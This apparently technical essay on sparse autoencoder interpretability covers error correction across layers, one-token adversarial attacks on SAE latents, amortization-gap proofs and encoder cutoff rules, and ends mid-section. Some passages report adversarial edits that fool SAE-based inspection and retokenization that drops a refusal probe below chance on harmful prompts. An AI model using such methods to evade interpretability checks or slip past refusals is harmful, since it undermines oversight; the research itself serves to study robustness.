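Interference causes errors in a language model only if later layers respond to it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this response in six language models. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. It hardly moved for small rotations, but the movement grew quickly beyond a certain angle.

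They then compared single directions with mixtures of two. Some directions stood for concepts such as gender or wealth, which they found by averaging the difference between matched sentences ("He ran home" and "She ran home"). Let a and b be the amounts of two directions in a mixture that is just large enough to get a clear response, and let a₀ and b₀ be the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. They fitted the rule

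(a/a₀)ᵖ + (b/b₀)ᵖ = 1.

If later layers react only to the overall size of a change, scaled by how sensitive they are to each direction, p is 2. For the concept directions, p was about 2.3, so mixtures had to be larger to have the same effect. For random directions, p was about 2. For the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, p was also above 2, but lower than for the concept directions.

This is expected if the model filters out interference while letting real features through, but the filter is weak. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be about 5% larger than a single direction to have the same effect. If the same rule holds for 50 equally sensitive, perpendicular directions, which the experiments did not test, the mixture has to be about 29% larger. The filter also can't stop an attack whose parts add up exactly along the target's direction, because later layers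 receive only the total.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar correcting effect in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Artificial activations came to behave more like natural ones as they passed through the layers. They describe the space of activations as divided into basins, regions towards which later layers pull nearby activations. Small changes within a basin tend to fade, but a change that crosses into another basin can have a large effect. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

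A small amount of interference could therefore flip a latent near its cutoff, then fade before reaching the output. Neither study recorded which latents flipped, so they don't show how often this happens.

### One changed token in a language model

Li and colleagues attacked SAE latents in language models directly. Each attack either replaced a single token of a short prompt or added one at the end. They attacked every position separately and averaged the results. They followed the prompt with the words "The previous sentence is about" and read the latents at the end of this phrase. The replaced or added token could therefore affect the latents only through the information that the model carries forward from earlier tokens.

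The prompts were harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B used JumpReLU, and the SAE for Llama 3 8B used TopK. Some attacks were meant to change as many of the most active latents as possible, and others were meant to turn one chosen latent on or off. Both kinds had a version that only moved away from the original and a version that imitated an unrelated prompt.

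In the main results, for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, changing one token reduced the overlap with a prompt's original list of most active latents from 100% to roughly 20–30%. Adding the token "MyBatis", the name of a software library, to a request for a threatening letter reduced the overlap to 20.2%. Attacks that imitated an unrelated prompt could roughly double the overlap with that prompt. For example, replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request about insider trading raised its overlap with a question about analog watches from 28.7% to 57.9%.

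The attacks could also flip more than 60% of the individually chosen latents, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a latent off. They consistently failed to turn on the latents with the lowest activation. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead latents, which never turn on.

Two comparisons help interpret these numbers. The first is the synonym swap mentioned earlier, averaged over 50 altered inputs. The second uses probes, which are linear classifiers trained to detect a broad property, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The table shows how much more often the probes missed that property after an adversarial change. The table's overlap ranges cover SAEs with different numbers of latents, and its miss-rate ranges cover the four kinds of prompt.

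| Model | Activation rule | Overlap after a synonym swap | Rise in the probe's miss rate after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 70.9–73.4% | 1.0–4.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 68.7–71.5% | 0–1.5 points |
| Llama 3 8B | TopK | 66.2% | 0–2.3 points |

A synonym flipped none of the individually chosen latents, but it may have flipped others. In a TopK SAE with a fixed k, only the k most active latents are on, provided their scores are positive. An overlap of 66.2% for Llama 3 8B should therefore mean that about a third of the active latents turned off and others replaced them. With JumpReLU, a latent can leave the list of most active latents and stay on, so the overlap doesn't give the number of flips.

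The synonym result also makes the adversarial figures less dramatic, because swapping in a synonym already removes about 30% of the list. The attack removes 70–80%, but it uses the most effective of as many as 2,000 candidate tokens, while the synonym figure is an average. The attack also changes the meaning of the text more than a synonym does. Testing a random unrelated word in the same position, or the most damaging of many synonyms, would separate the effect of new content from the effect of the search.

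### Whether the model stayed the same

Li and colleagues conclude from the probes that their attacks did not substantially alter the model's internal representations. If so, the flips would come mostly from the SAE, but the probes covered only broad properties.

A linear probe measures the activation along one direction, so movement perpendicular to that direction does not affect its reading. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. If a narrow feature disappears and the activation moves by 10 along that feature's direction, the probe's reading typically changes by about 0.16. The probe would therefore fail to detect the loss of almost any feature unrelated to its topic. The miss rate is also coarse, because a prompt counts only if its reading crosses the probe's cutoff, and a clearly harmful prompt may be far from it.

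*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) gives an example of what a topic probe can miss. When attackers split harmful prompts into unusual tokens, a topic probe stayed above chance while a refusal probe on the same activations fell below chance.

The comparison between the probe and the SAE is also uneven. Li and colleagues searched for tokens that would change the latents, then checked whether the same tokens fooled the probe. These attacks had little effect on broad probes, but a search aimed at the probe might succeed, so the result does not show that probes are harder to attack than latents.

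The flips themselves are evidence that the activation moved. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has score s and cutoff θ. To turn it off, the score has to fall by at least s − θ. The score changes by e_j·Δh, which can't be larger than the length of e_j times the length of Δh, so

‖Δh‖ ≥ (s − θ)/‖e_j‖.

Some of the latents that Li and colleagues chose to turn off were the most active ones on the original prompt, and the activation has to move furthest to turn these off. In one example, changing "Colgate to cut workforce" to "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" dropped a latent from 4th place to 1,247th. An attack like this can't rely on the latent already being close to its cutoff. The movement could still be small compared with the whole activation, which may be many times longer than any one latent's contribution.

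Some of those flips may have been appropriate because the underlying features had changed. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit to the text makes a small change to its meaning, but one of their attacks turned "Federated sales decline in August" into "Federated defenses decline in August", which should turn off a latent for retail sales. Similarly, "Ethereum" introduces cryptocurrency to a prompt that did not mention it, so a latent for cryptocurrency should turn on.

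Other examples are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues took a latent that responds to verbs such as "hurled" and "fled", and measured its activation at "hurled" in a sentence about a man who had been stabbed several times. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" turned the latent off, although "hurled" still described the same action. They also had the models summarize the altered prompts and found that the summaries rarely reflected the new tokens. Both suggest that at least some flips were unwarranted. However, the evidence comes from selected examples and informal checks, and an unwarranted flip could come from either interference in the model or encoder error.

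### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The simplest measurement to report would be the size of Δh relative to h for adversarial tokens, random tokens and synonyms. If adversarial tokens moved the activation no further than synonyms did but still flipped many more latents, the attack would have to depend on the direction of the movement.

To examine the direction, split Δh into a part along the latent's decoder direction d_j and a remainder q perpendicular to it:

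Δh = (d_j·Δh)d_j + q.

The latent's score then changes by

e_j·Δh = (d_j·Δh)(e_j·d_j) + e_j·q.

If most of the change comes from the first term, the activation moved along the latent's dictionary direction. If most of it comes from e_j·q, the encoder responded to something else.

When the first term is large, the activation may have moved because the feature changed or because other features added up along its direction, as in the pentagon. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know whether the feature should have changed. Stevinson and colleagues could work this out exactly in their toy task. In ordinary text, the nearest substitute is an edit that leaves the relevant word and its meaning alone, like the change to "Mesozoic".

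Measuring the effect on later layers requires an intervention, in which the experimenter runs the original prompt, adds only (d_j·Δh)d_j to the activation, and measures the change in the output or in a late layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's method provides a suitable comparison by measuring the response to a change of the same size in random directions. A clear response would mean that the model, like the SAE, is sensitive to movement along d_j. If there were no response, that would mean the movement flipped the latent without affecting later layers, at least on that prompt.

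Replacing the activation with the SAE's full reconstruction would not isolate the effect of a flip, because it also changes everything the SAE fails to capture. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) made this replacement in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* and found that fewer attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded, but their main results concern the model's answers and do not isolate the effect of a flip.

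None of these measurements tests the encoder's accuracy. Testing it would require re-encoding the attacked activations with a better sparse solver and the same dictionary. If interference had pushed the activation along d_j, latent j would usually flip in the new code too.

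## The amortization gap of a one-pass encoder

An SAE's encoder can return a wrong code because training settled on poor weights or because no weights are good enough. Mencattini and colleagues note that the amortization gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation. More data and longer training can improve the weights. But O'Neill and colleagues (ICML 2025) proved that when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, an encoder consisting of one matrix multiplication and a cutoff has a limit that training cannot remove.

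### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a model stores n features in m dimensions, with m smaller than n. At most k features are active at once, where k is at least 2, and any combination of up to k features can occur. O'Neill and colleagues also assume that a good enough solver could recover the codes. For this, m must be at least k log(n/k), and the dictionary D must have the restricted isometry property. This means that D roughly preserves the length of sparse codes:

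(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k nonzero entries, where δ is a constant below 1. Two different codes with k active features each differ in at most 2k entries, so D cannot send them to the same activation.

Under the theorem's assumptions, an encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU always has an amortization gap. Even with the best training, it returns a wrong code for at least one possible activation.

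The proof uses the score each latent gets from each feature. Let G be the n × n matrix WD. Ignoring the learned offsets for now, its entry G_ij = e_i·d_j is the score of latent i when only feature j is active, at strength 1.

1. Each column of G is W applied to a vector with m coordinates. At most m of the columns can therefore be linearly independent, so G has rank at most m.
2. When feature i alone is active at strength 1, latent i must output 1, so G_ii = 1. The other latents must output 0, so their scores must be zero or negative.
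3. When features i and j are both active at strength 1, their scores add up. Latent i gets 1 + G_ij and must still output 1, so G_ij = 0.
4. This holds for every pair, so G has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a matrix has rank n, which is larger than m, and this contradicts the first step.

The third step explains why the ReLU doesn't help. It can zero out negative leakage into a latent that should be off, but it leaves the score of an active latent unchanged, including any leakage. TopK and JumpReLU also leave active latents' scores unchanged, so the same argument applies to them. Offsets don't help either, because latent i must output 1 when its feature has strength 1 and 2 when it has strength 2, which forces its offset to be zero.

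The proof never uses the restricted isometry property. That assumption serves to show that the encoder fails on problems a solver could solve. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether real SAE dictionaries satisfy such conditions.

The limit on rank also gives the leakage a minimum size. In a matrix of rank m, the sum of the squared entries is at least the square of the sum of the diagonal, divided by m. If every latent reads its own feature correctly, the diagonal of G adds up to n, so the squared entries add up to at least n²/m. The diagonal accounts for n of that, and the rest is leakage. Averaged over all pairs, the typical leakage (the root mean square) is at least

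√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

The Welch bound from the previous section also holds for an encoder whose rows differ from the decoder's directions. Training can shift most of the leakage onto pairs of features that rarely occur together, but it can't reduce the average leakage over all pairs below this bound.

### Three features in a plane

O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three features in two dimensions, at most two of them active. The failure is easy to compute if the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

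d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If strengths can't be negative, every activation has exactly one code with at most two active features, and a solver can always find it. The directions divide the plane into three wedges, and the code uses the two directions on either side of the activation.

If the encoder uses the same three vectors with no offsets, each active feature subtracts half its strength from the scores of the other two latents.

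| True strengths | Scores | Code after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | (0.9, −0.3, −0.6) | (0.9, 0, 0) |

In the first row, the encoder activates the correct latents but halves both strengths. In the second row, latent 2 is off even though feature 2 is present.

Changing the encoder weights only moves the error to different inputs. The three directions add up to zero, so if latent 2 reads its own feature correctly, its leakage from features 1 and 3 must add up to −1. One possible row has no leakage from feature 1 and −1 from feature 3. It reads feature 2 correctly when features 1 and 2 are active, but returns z₂ − z₃ when features 2 and 3 are active. Swapping the two leakages gives a row that is correct when features 2 and 3 are active, but returns z₂ − z₁ when features 1 and 2 are active. The true strength is the larger of the two rows'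 readings, or zero if both are negative. An encoder with a second layer can compute both readings and keep the larger one, but a one-pass encoder has only one reading per latent.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on a problem of this size, in which one pair of features never occurred together during training. The SAEs failed on that pair even when they could learn from the true codes. Sparse coding recovered all the strengths, up to a change of scale.

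### What one pass can recover

The theorem holds even if the encoder fails on only one activation, and a slightly wrong strength counts as a failure even if the support is right. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how often latents are wrongly on or off in practice. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this, and contrast their result with earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder finds the right support with high probability when the codes are random.

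*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) proves such a result for a ReLU layer whose rows are close to the true directions. The layer subtracts a fixed amount from every score, equal to twice the leakage expected if all k active features leaked as much as possible in the positive direction. Latents for absent features then rarely get a positive score, while those for active features stay on if even the weakest active feature is strong enough to survive the subtraction. The bound on the chance of error shrinks exponentially as k grows. The conditions are strict, and the simulations, which had up to 4,096 features in 100 dimensions, had only about two features active at a time. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) proves similar results for non-negative codes, with either a ReLU or a fixed threshold.

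Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, allowed far more active features by assuming that strengths are positive or negative at random, so that leakage tends to cancel. If the set of active features is random too, one linear pass and a threshold can find it even when the number of active features grows almost as fast as the number of dimensions. They add that iterative methods are unnecessary in this setting because the strengths don't vary widely. But SAE codes are non-negative, and related features occur together in text, so leakage may cancel less.

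The range of strengths matters for TopK as well. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) shows that one TopK pass finds the true support if the overlaps in the dictionary are small enough. To see how small, suppose that each latent reads its own feature correctly, that no other feature leaks more than μ times its strength, and that all active strengths lie between a and b. The score of an active latent is then at least a − (k − 1)bμ, and the score of an inactive one is at most kbμ. TopK is certain to keep the right latents if

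(2k − 1)μ < a/b.

For 128,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, μ can't be below the Welch bound of 0.015. At that value, the condition guarantees the right support for up to 33 equally strong features, but for only 3 if some are ten times as strong as others. This is a worst-case guarantee, so TopK will often succeed beyond it, but weak features are harder to recover when strong ones are also active.

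### The cost in dimensions

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) measured how much harder it is to read features linearly than with a solver. The paper separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first, linear representation, is that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, adds that each feature has a vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength, to within some error ε.

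If any reading method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover every code exactly, by choosing the code with the smallest L1 norm. For linear reading, Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as

k² log(n/k) / log k,

and that growth proportional to k² log n is enough.

The number of dimensions needed grows with k² because leakage adds up. In the worst case, all k active features leak with the same sign, so each can leak at most about ε/k if the total is to stay below ε. Packing n directions with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to (k/ε)² log n. The lower bound shows that no arrangement can manage with far fewer. With too few dimensions, at least 2k features must leak more than ε/k into the same reading. At least k of those leak with the same sign, and together they push the error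 above ε.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding an offset and a ReLU to each reading doesn't avoid the lower bound, even for features that are either on or off. If a latent's output separates the inputs that contain the feature from those that don't, its score before the ReLU must already separate them, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. The same is true of JumpReLU. So a one-pass encoder can be wrong about which features are present, as well as about their exact strengths. The argument doesn't apply to TopK, where the cutoff for one latent depends on the scores of the others.

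Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied both formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. With all unknown constants set to 1, a solver needs about 920 dimensions and a linear reading needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the solver but far too few for the linear reading.

Both figures are rough, and the second is less reliable. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, solvers began to succeed at about twice the number the formula gives, or 1,840 here, which is still below 4,096. But the lower bound for linear reading requires the allowed error to exceed √5 k^1.5/√n, which is 2.2 in this example, while the strengths are at most 1. The version for on/off features has a looser condition, which the example meets, but its constant is also unknown.

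The quadratic cost also depends on requiring success for every combination of features. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) considers random dictionaries and asks only for success with high probability. Without noise, keeping the k directions that correlate most strongly with the activation finds the right support if there are more than

(8/r) k log(n − k)

dimensions. The number r compares the weakest active feature with the average one, and is 1 if all are equally strong. The L1 solver needs about 2k log(n − k) + k + 1. Both counts grow roughly in proportion to k, with no square.

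| What has to succeed | Dimensions for a million features, 100 active |
|---|---|
| Solver, every combination, constant set to 1 | 920 |
| Linear reading, every combination, constant set to 1 | 20,000 |
| L1 solver, most combinations | about 2,900 |
| Keeping the k strongest correlations, most combinations, equal strengths | 11,000 is enough |

If r is 0.1 instead of 1, the last figure rises to about 110,000. The method may work with fewer dimensions, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. At 4,096 dimensions, theory therefore gives good reason to expect a solver to succeed in this example, but it gives no such assurance for a one-pass encoder.

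### Tests with known features

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In most experiments they used 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. They compared four ways of computing a code:

- an ordinary SAE encoder;
- a multilayer encoder, which passes the activation through one or more hidden layers first;
- sparse coding, which optimizes the codes and the dictionary by gradient steps;
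- inference-time optimization, which keeps the SAE's dictionary but replaces its encoder with an optimizer that works on each input separately.

Their main measure was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation, across many inputs, between each true feature and the latent paired with it. An MCC of 1 means the latents match the features perfectly, up to scale and sign. An encoder that halves every strength can therefore score 1, although it is a failure under the theorem. MCC is also a poor direct measure of flips, since a few small, wrong activations hardly change a correlation.

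The differences between methods are more informative than the absolute MCC values. The strengths came from a standard normal distribution, so about half were negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't output negative numbers. Even an encoder that returned every positive strength exactly, and zero otherwise, would have an MCC of only about 0.73.

The cleanest test of the encoder trained it directly on the true codes, without a dictionary. A multilayer encoder with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. Since both had the same training targets, this difference reflects what the two kinds of encoder can compute and learn. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites older work with a similar result, in which predicting a solver's codes required a specialized recurrent network, even with those codes as training data.

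In the next experiment, the methods received the true dictionary but not the codes. The multilayer encoders were nearly 10% ahead of the SAE encoder, and inference-time optimization, starting from the SAE's codes, did best. This comparison is less even because, as O'Neill and colleagues describe it, the optimizer's objective included an L1 penalty, while the encoders learned only to reconstruct the activation. With more features than dimensions, many codes reconstruct an activation equally well, so the encoders' training did less to favor the sparse one.

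When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding reached an MCC more than 10% higher than the others. But its dictionary was also about 10% better than the SAE's, so better inference may not explain the whole advantage. Inference-time optimization did only about as well as the SAE's encoder here, although it had outperformed the encoder when the dictionary was correct. In this setting, the SAE's learned dictionary seems to have been a bigger problem than its encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later reached the same conclusion in larger tests.

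The encoder may be partly responsible for a bad dictionary, because the two are trained together. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes several faults of SAEs to the shared encoder, including feature absorption and latents that never turn on. Methods that rely less on a shared encoder reduced these faults.

The main setting is tiny and may also be too hard. If solvers need twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, they would need about 10 to recover 3 active features out of 16, but the experiments had only 8. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the numbers of features and dimensions, sparse coding beat the SAE almost everywhere, and its lead was larger where theory predicts that recovery is possible. The multilayer encoder and the SAE performed about equally in most of these settings.

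They also ran a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, which should be solvable by the same rule. The multilayer encoders' advantage over the SAE grew slightly. This shows that the limit on one-pass encoders persists at a larger scale, but the test covered only the case with known codes, so it doesn't show how much the limit matters when the dictionary is learned too.

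In another variation, some features were much more common and stronger than others, as is probably true in language models. The methods ranked in broadly the same order, but sparse coding's lead shrank when both the codes and the dictionary were unknown.

The results also depend on the implementation. A standard dictionary-learning program clearly outperformed O'Neill and colleagues' own versions of all the methods. Their sparse coding left every latent slightly above zero, so which latents counted as active depended entirely on the cutoff applied afterwards. They left tests of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to future work.

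Later work suggests that newer SAEs have an amortization gap too. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that optimizing the code separately for each input improved reconstruction and the recovery of true strengths. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a TopK encoder with a method that also picks its latents in one step but then refits their strengths by least squares. The two sets of chosen latents overlapped by about 82%, and the refit lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. The paper attributes this to better strengths on the chosen latents, and an error in strength alone doesn't turn a latent on or off.

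### From inaccuracy to flips

None of these experiments made a small change to an input and counted flips, and an encoder can be inaccurate without being unstable. Write the score of latent j as

s_j = z*_j + E_j,

where z*_j is its strength in the best sparse code and E_j is the encoder's error. If an edit leaves E_j unchanged, the score moves exactly as much as the best code does, however large the error is. The gap can cause a flip in two ways: the error may change with the input, or a steady error may already have brought the score close to the cutoff.

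The three features in the plane show both effects. Suppose feature 2 stays at strength 0.2 while an edit raises feature 1 from 0.3 to 0.5. The best code gives latent 2 a strength of 0.2 throughout. The encoder gives it a score of 0.05 before the edit and −0.05 after it, so latent 2 turns off. The encoder's error was already −0.15 before the edit, which was most of the margin, and the edit increased it to −0.25.

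When features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, the encoder's error is −0.5, twice as large as before. But latent 2 has a score of 0.5 and stays on until feature 1 doubles in strength, so its reading is more stable even though it is less accurate.

A constant error only shifts the feature strength at which a latent flips. If the encoder always underestimated feature 2 by 0.15, latent 2 would turn off when the feature fell from 0.2 to 0.1, but changes in feature 1 would have no effect on it. Overestimating the feature would make an active latent harder to turn off.

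An edit can also increase the error by combining features in unfamiliar ways. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the gap can be small on inputs like the training data and widen when features occur together in new ways, because the encoder has adapted to the old combinations. An adversarial token may well create such new combinations, though their experiments measured recovery and did not test attacks.

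*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* connects error to instability more directly. Its theory traces part of the error in the latents to instability in the encoder and decoder together. The paper reports that a training penalty that makes the latents more self-consistent improved their recovery and the quality of the representation, but these gains don't establish that latents flip less often when someone edits the input.

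Reducing the error doesn't necessarily make a latent steadier. With features 1 and 2 active in the plane, the row that recovers feature 2 exactly has length 1.15, while the original encoder's row has length 1, so a disturbance of a given size can move the exact estimate 15% further.

In a large model, much of the leakage stays the same from one input to the next. Suppose 100 randomly chosen features are active at strength 1, with the minimum leakage of 0.015 per pair, and an edit replaces 10 of them. The total leakage into an unrelated latent is typically about 0.15 both before and after the edit, but it changes by only about 0.07 because the other 90 features leak as they did before. A change of this size would rarely flip a latent whose score is 0.3 from its cutoff, but could easily flip one 0.03 away.

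## Cutoffs in ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU encoders

A latent flips when its score crosses a cutoff set by the activation rule. This cutoff is fixed after training in ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, but in TopK encoders it changes with each input because it depends on the other latents' scores.

### The rules and their margins

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU encoders all compute the same score for each latent j, s_j = e_j·(h − b) + c_j, and a latent that is on takes its score as its value. Here tₖ is the kth largest score on a given activation, tₖ₊₁ is the next largest, and θ_j is the threshold JumpReLU learns for latent j. The margins below follow Li.

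| Rule | Latent j is on if | Margin when on | Margin when off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | s_j > 0 | s_j | −s_j |
| JumpReLU | s_j > θ_j | s_j − θ_j | θ_j − s_j |
| TopK | s_j > 0 and s_j is among the k largest | s_j − max(tₖ₊₁, 0) | max(tₖ, 0) − s_j |

The TopK row includes zeros because the SAEs studied by Li and by Huang and colleagues keep the k largest scores but discard any of those that are negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines TopK without this second step. If fewer than k scores are positive, the cutoff is zero and TopK behaves like ReLU. Huang and colleagues report that this often happens when k is large.

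JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, whereas TopK allows at most k on every token.

In training, BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest scores across a batch of B activations, so one token can have more than k active latents and another fewer. Under this rule, a latent could turn off on one prompt because of the other prompts in its batch, so researchers switch to a fixed threshold after training. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) sets this threshold to the smallest positive score that BatchTopK kept in a batch, averaged over held-out batches. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes the resulting SAE as a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, so the margins in the JumpReLU row apply to it.

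### The smallest change that flips a latent

A margin says how far the score must move, but an edit to the text moves the activation. The earlier lower bound on the change that turns off a JumpReLU latent, its margin divided by ‖e_j‖, is exact, because a change along e_j reaches it. The same holds for turning a latent on and for ReLU, so the smallest change Δh that brings latent j to its cutoff has length

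|s_j − θ_j| / ‖e_j‖,

with θ_j = 0 for ReLU.

The length of the smallest change that flips a latent is better than the margin for comparing latents, because the scale of a score is partly arbitrary. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) rescale each latent of a JumpReLU SAE by its threshold θ_j. They divide its encoder row by θ_j, multiply its decoder column by θ_j, and adjust the offset so that the reconstruction stays the same. This divides both the margin and the length of the encoder row by θ_j, so the smallest change that flips the latent is unaffected.

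TopK is more complicated. An active latent j can turn off in two ways. Its score can fall to zero, which takes a change of length at least s_j/‖e_j‖. Or k other latents can outrank it. At most k − 1 others were on to begin with, so at least one latent l that was off must overtake it. The gap between them, s_j − s_l, changes by (e_j − e_l)·Δh, so closing it takes a change of length at least (s_j − s_l)/‖e_j − e_l‖. Latent j therefore stays on as long as ‖Δh‖ is less than the smaller of

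s_j/‖e_j‖ and the minimum, over all inactive l, of (s_j − s_l)/‖e_j − e_l‖.

This is a lower bound on the length of the change needed to flip the latent, because a change that lifts l above j may also push another active latent below j, which leaves j in the top k.

Under TopK, how easily one latent replaces another depends on the angle between their encoder rows as well as the gap between their scores. The easiest replacement may therefore not be the latent with the next-highest score. Suppose two encoder rows have length 1 and their scores differ by 0.1. If the rows are perpendicular, an input change of length 0.071 can close the gap by lowering one score and raising the other. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, closing the gap takes a change of 0.224, because most changes move both scores together. A JumpReLU latent with the same row length and a margin of 0.1 needs a change of 0.1. So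 the same margin can take a larger or smaller change to close under TopK than under JumpReLU, depending on the competing latents.

All these lengths are for a change in the most damaging direction, which a paraphrase is unlikely to produce. In 4,096 dimensions, a change in a random direction typically has to be about 64 times as long to move a single score by the same amount.

### What happens at the cutoff

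In a hypothetical example, three latents have scores of 1, 0.60 and 0.55, and an edit raises the last score to 0.65 without affecting the others. Every JumpReLU threshold is 0.58, and TopK uses k = 2.

| Rule | Code before | Code after | Squared change in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0.60, 0.55) | (1, 0.60, 0.65) | 0.01 |
| JumpReLU | (1, 0.60, 0) | (1, 0.60, 0.65) | 0.42 |
| TopK | (1, 0.60, 0) | (1, 0, 0.65) | 0.78 |

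Under ReLU, no latent flips, because latent 3 was already on. If its score had crossed zero instead, it would have turned on with a value near zero. ReLU is continuous, so a small change in a score makes a small change in the code. Under JumpReLU, a latent's value jumps from zero to at least its threshold when it turns on.

Under TopK, latent 2 turns off although its own score has not changed. This can't happen under ReLU or JumpReLU, where a latent's state depends only on its own score. Li proves that an active latent whose score falls by less than its margin can turn off only if an inactive latent rises far enough to make up the difference. Li also shows that nothing flips if every score moves by less than both tₖ and half the gap between tₖ and tₖ₊₁. A TopK value jumps only because of a change in rank, and it still passes continuously through zero when the latent turns off because its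 score became negative.

*AbsTopK* (2025) traces this difference to the penalty that each rule corresponds to. ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty whose weight goes to zero, and JumpReLU and TopK correspond to penalties on the number of active latents. To see why the penalty matters, take a single latent with score s. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best value z ≥ 0 minimizes

½(z − s)² + λz,

which gives z = s − λ, or zero if that is negative. The value grows smoothly from zero. If being on instead has a fixed cost λ, then setting z = s costs λ and setting z = 0 costs s²/2. The latent should turn on when s exceeds √(2λ), and its value is then √(2λ) from the start.

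Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how far an L1 penalty lowers the values of active latents in SAEs trained on a small synthetic model. Bal kept the same latents active and recomputed their best values. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the best values were 22.5% higher than the encoder's own, while for a TopK SAE they were almost the same. Under ReLU, an active latent's value is also its margin above the cutoff, so other things being equal, this shrinkage means a smaller drop can turn the latent off.

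TopK has the opposite weakness, because competition between latents can keep one off even when its direction is right. Bal's synthetic model represented 22 known features well. In a poorly trained SAE, all 22 had a latent whose decoder direction closely matched the feature's, but 17 of these latents never turned on when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, only 2 latents failed this way. Bal attributes some of these failures to TopK competition and others to features that the model stored in opposite directions.

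### How small interventions change a TopK code

Li's experiments on small Pythia models, described earlier, also show how often these jumps occur. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one active latent to zero changed the set of active latents one layer later in 74% to 89% of cases. Even reducing one latent's value by 10% did so in 19% to 25% of cases.

Latents flip partly because some inactive latents have scores very close to the cutoff. The median distance from the cutoff to the nearest inactive latent was between 0.008 and 0.018 in activation units. The cutoff was between 6% and 15% of the largest score at the same position, so a latent has a noticeable value as soon as it turns on. When an intervention changed the selection, the latents that turned on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. At the median, such a latent's value moved 5.7 to 10.1 times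 as far as its score.

Li also tested a pair of ReLU SAEs. Zeroing one latent pushed at least one later latent across zero in 69% of cases, so flips were nearly as common as with TopK. But the latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change in the code.

The comparison is not matched. Li warns that the ReLU SAEs came from a different library, with a different training budget and context length. They also had many more active latents. Li zeroed every active latent at each of 512 positions, and the counts imply about 87 per position in the earlier ReLU SAE, compared with 16 in the TopK SAE for the same model and layer. Removing one of 87 is probably a smaller disturbance than removing one of 16. The exact percentages therefore depend on how well the SAEs are matched, but the contrast between a small change and a jump does not, because it follows from the encoders' cutoff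 rules.

A small margin alone does not identify which latents will flip. For one Pythia-70M pair, Li tried to predict which latents would turn on, given the number that would. Choosing the inactive latents closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time. Choosing those with the largest predicted rise in score was right less than 3% of the time, presumably because most of them started far below the cutoff. Adding each latent's predicted change to its score and applying TopK again was right 85% of the time.

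Selecting again also reduced the median error in the predicted code, relative to the size of the true change, from 0.739 to 0.121. But although it predicted the flips, it nearly doubled the error in the predicted preference between verb forms when Li wrote the predicted codes back into the model.

### Crowding at the cutoff

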